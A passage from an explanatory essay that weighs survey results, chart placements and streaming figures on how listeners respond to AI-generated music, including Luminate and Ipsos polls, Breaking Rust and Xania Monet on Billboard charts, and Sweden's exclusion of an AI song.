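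Among Gen Z and Gen Alpha, defined here as roughly ages 13 to 28, the figure fell from −6 to −16. That was the largest drop of any age group, although young people were still less negative than the population as a whole.

Interest in AI music seems to have dropped over one summer, although the headline of Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) said that listeners like it "less and less." In Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026), 44 percent of respondents in September were less interested and 24 percent were more interested, for a net interest of −20. Interest then stayed the same until November. The Velvet Sundown became famous that July, so the publicity may have contributed to the drop.

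The result for young people is also less certain than the one for everyone. Luminate surveyed about 450 of them each time, and with samples of that size, a change of around 10 points is just small enough that it could be chance. The similar result in September makes chance a less likely explanation, but the survey can't establish that young people turned against AI music faster than older people did. Their disappointment may also not be specific to music. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reported that the share of Gen Z who said AI excited them fell from 36 to 22 percent in a year.

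Luminate also asked music listeners how comfortable they were with various uses of AI. Forty-six percent were uncomfortable with a new song composed by AI, 24 percent were comfortable and 30 percent were indifferent. The uncomfortable listeners outnumbered the comfortable ones but were less than half of those surveyed.

People aren't always consistent about what they say they would do. In the Ipsos survey, 66 percent of streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, and 40 percent said they would skip it without listening. The two figures add up to 106 percent, so at least 6 percent of users must have said both.

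### AI songs on the charts

Lahiri takes a different view from Michigan Public, writing that more listeners seem not to care who made a song as long as they enjoy it, and that AI songs topping charts show growing demand. Topping some charts takes more demand than topping others.

| Chart | What it ranks | AI act |
|---|---|---|
| Billboard Country Digital Song Sales | Paid downloads | Breaking Rust, number one in November 2025 |
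| Billboard Adult R&B Airplay | Radio play | Xania Monet, top 30 in 2025 |
| Billboard Hot R&B Songs | Streams, radio play and sales combined | Xania Monet |
| Spotify's Swedish chart | Streams on Spotify | Jacub, number one in January 2026 |

A song's position on these charts depends on how other songs do that week, so no fixed number of sales or streams gets it on. Few people still buy downloads, so "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, an AI country act, needed only about 3,000 to reach number one. At $1.29 each, that is less than $4,000 in sales. A radio chart mostly reflects station programmers' choices. The combined chart is better evidence of public interest.

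Schomer lists 14 of the best-known AI acts, which together had about 522 million American streams by late February 2026. Monet had 117 million and Breaking Rust 71 million, while the Velvet Sundown had only 4.4 million despite its fame. Americans stream more than a trillion songs a year, so the combined total for all 14 acts equals less than 0.06 percent of a year's listening.

Streams don't always mean that listeners chose the song, since a playlist may have put it on. Spotify stopped recommending AI Personas by default in the autumn of 2026, which could make their later stream counts more informative. If an act keeps most of its plays without recommendations, people are probably looking for it.

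The Swedish song "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know, you're not mine") had more than five million plays on Spotify, in a country of under 11 million people. IFPI Sweden, the trade body behind the official national chart, still excluded it under a rule against songs that are mainly AI-generated. Billboard had let AI songs onto its charts in 2025.

The Swedish rule is closer to public opinion, at least as Ipsos measured it. In its survey, 52 percent of respondents didn't want fully AI-generated songs in the main charts, and only 11 percent wanted charts to treat them equally. But IFPI Sweden has to decide when a song is "mainly" AI. Its chart also no longer fully reflects what Swedes listen to, so the absence of AI songs from it isn't evidence that listeners rejected them.

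### What listeners' reactions mean for the artists' arguments

Lurelin argues that a song needs a life behind it. Listeners' inability to identify AI music in a blind test doesn't refute that. A man who can't tell a forged letter from one his grandmother wrote would still care which he had. The Wu and Holmes experiment gives Lurelin some support, because people imagined more stories when they believed a person had composed the music.

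Blind tests count against the claim that people can always hear when a song has no life behind it. In the Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri experiment, listeners associated human music with "soul" and imperfection, yet most attributed the calm human piece to AI. Of those who preferred the AI piece when the pieces were unlabeled, 94 percent thought a human had composed it. They may have wanted human music and misidentified it. A label would have let them choose, as it would have for the woman who cried at a generated ballad on the radio.

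Surveys can't show that people who dislike AI music have stopped listening to it. In the same experiment, even participants who strongly opposed AI in music preferred the AI pieces two-thirds of the time, probably because many thought humans had made the pieces. *Majority of Gen Z and millennials are listening to AI music* (Marshall, 2026) reported on a Morgan Stanley survey in which most young adults said they listened to AI music, weeks after Luminate found their interest in it had fallen.

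Many people may also be listening to AI-generated music without knowing it. In the Ipsos survey, 58 percent of streaming users believed their service had never recommended fully AI-generated music to them. Yet a year later, more than half of Deezer's new users already had at least one such track in their playlists.

Deezer now lets listeners hide AI music, which 45 percent of streaming users told Ipsos they would like to do. The company could publish how many people turn the filter on and how many later turn it off. Those figures would be better evidence of how much listeners mind AI music than survey answers are.
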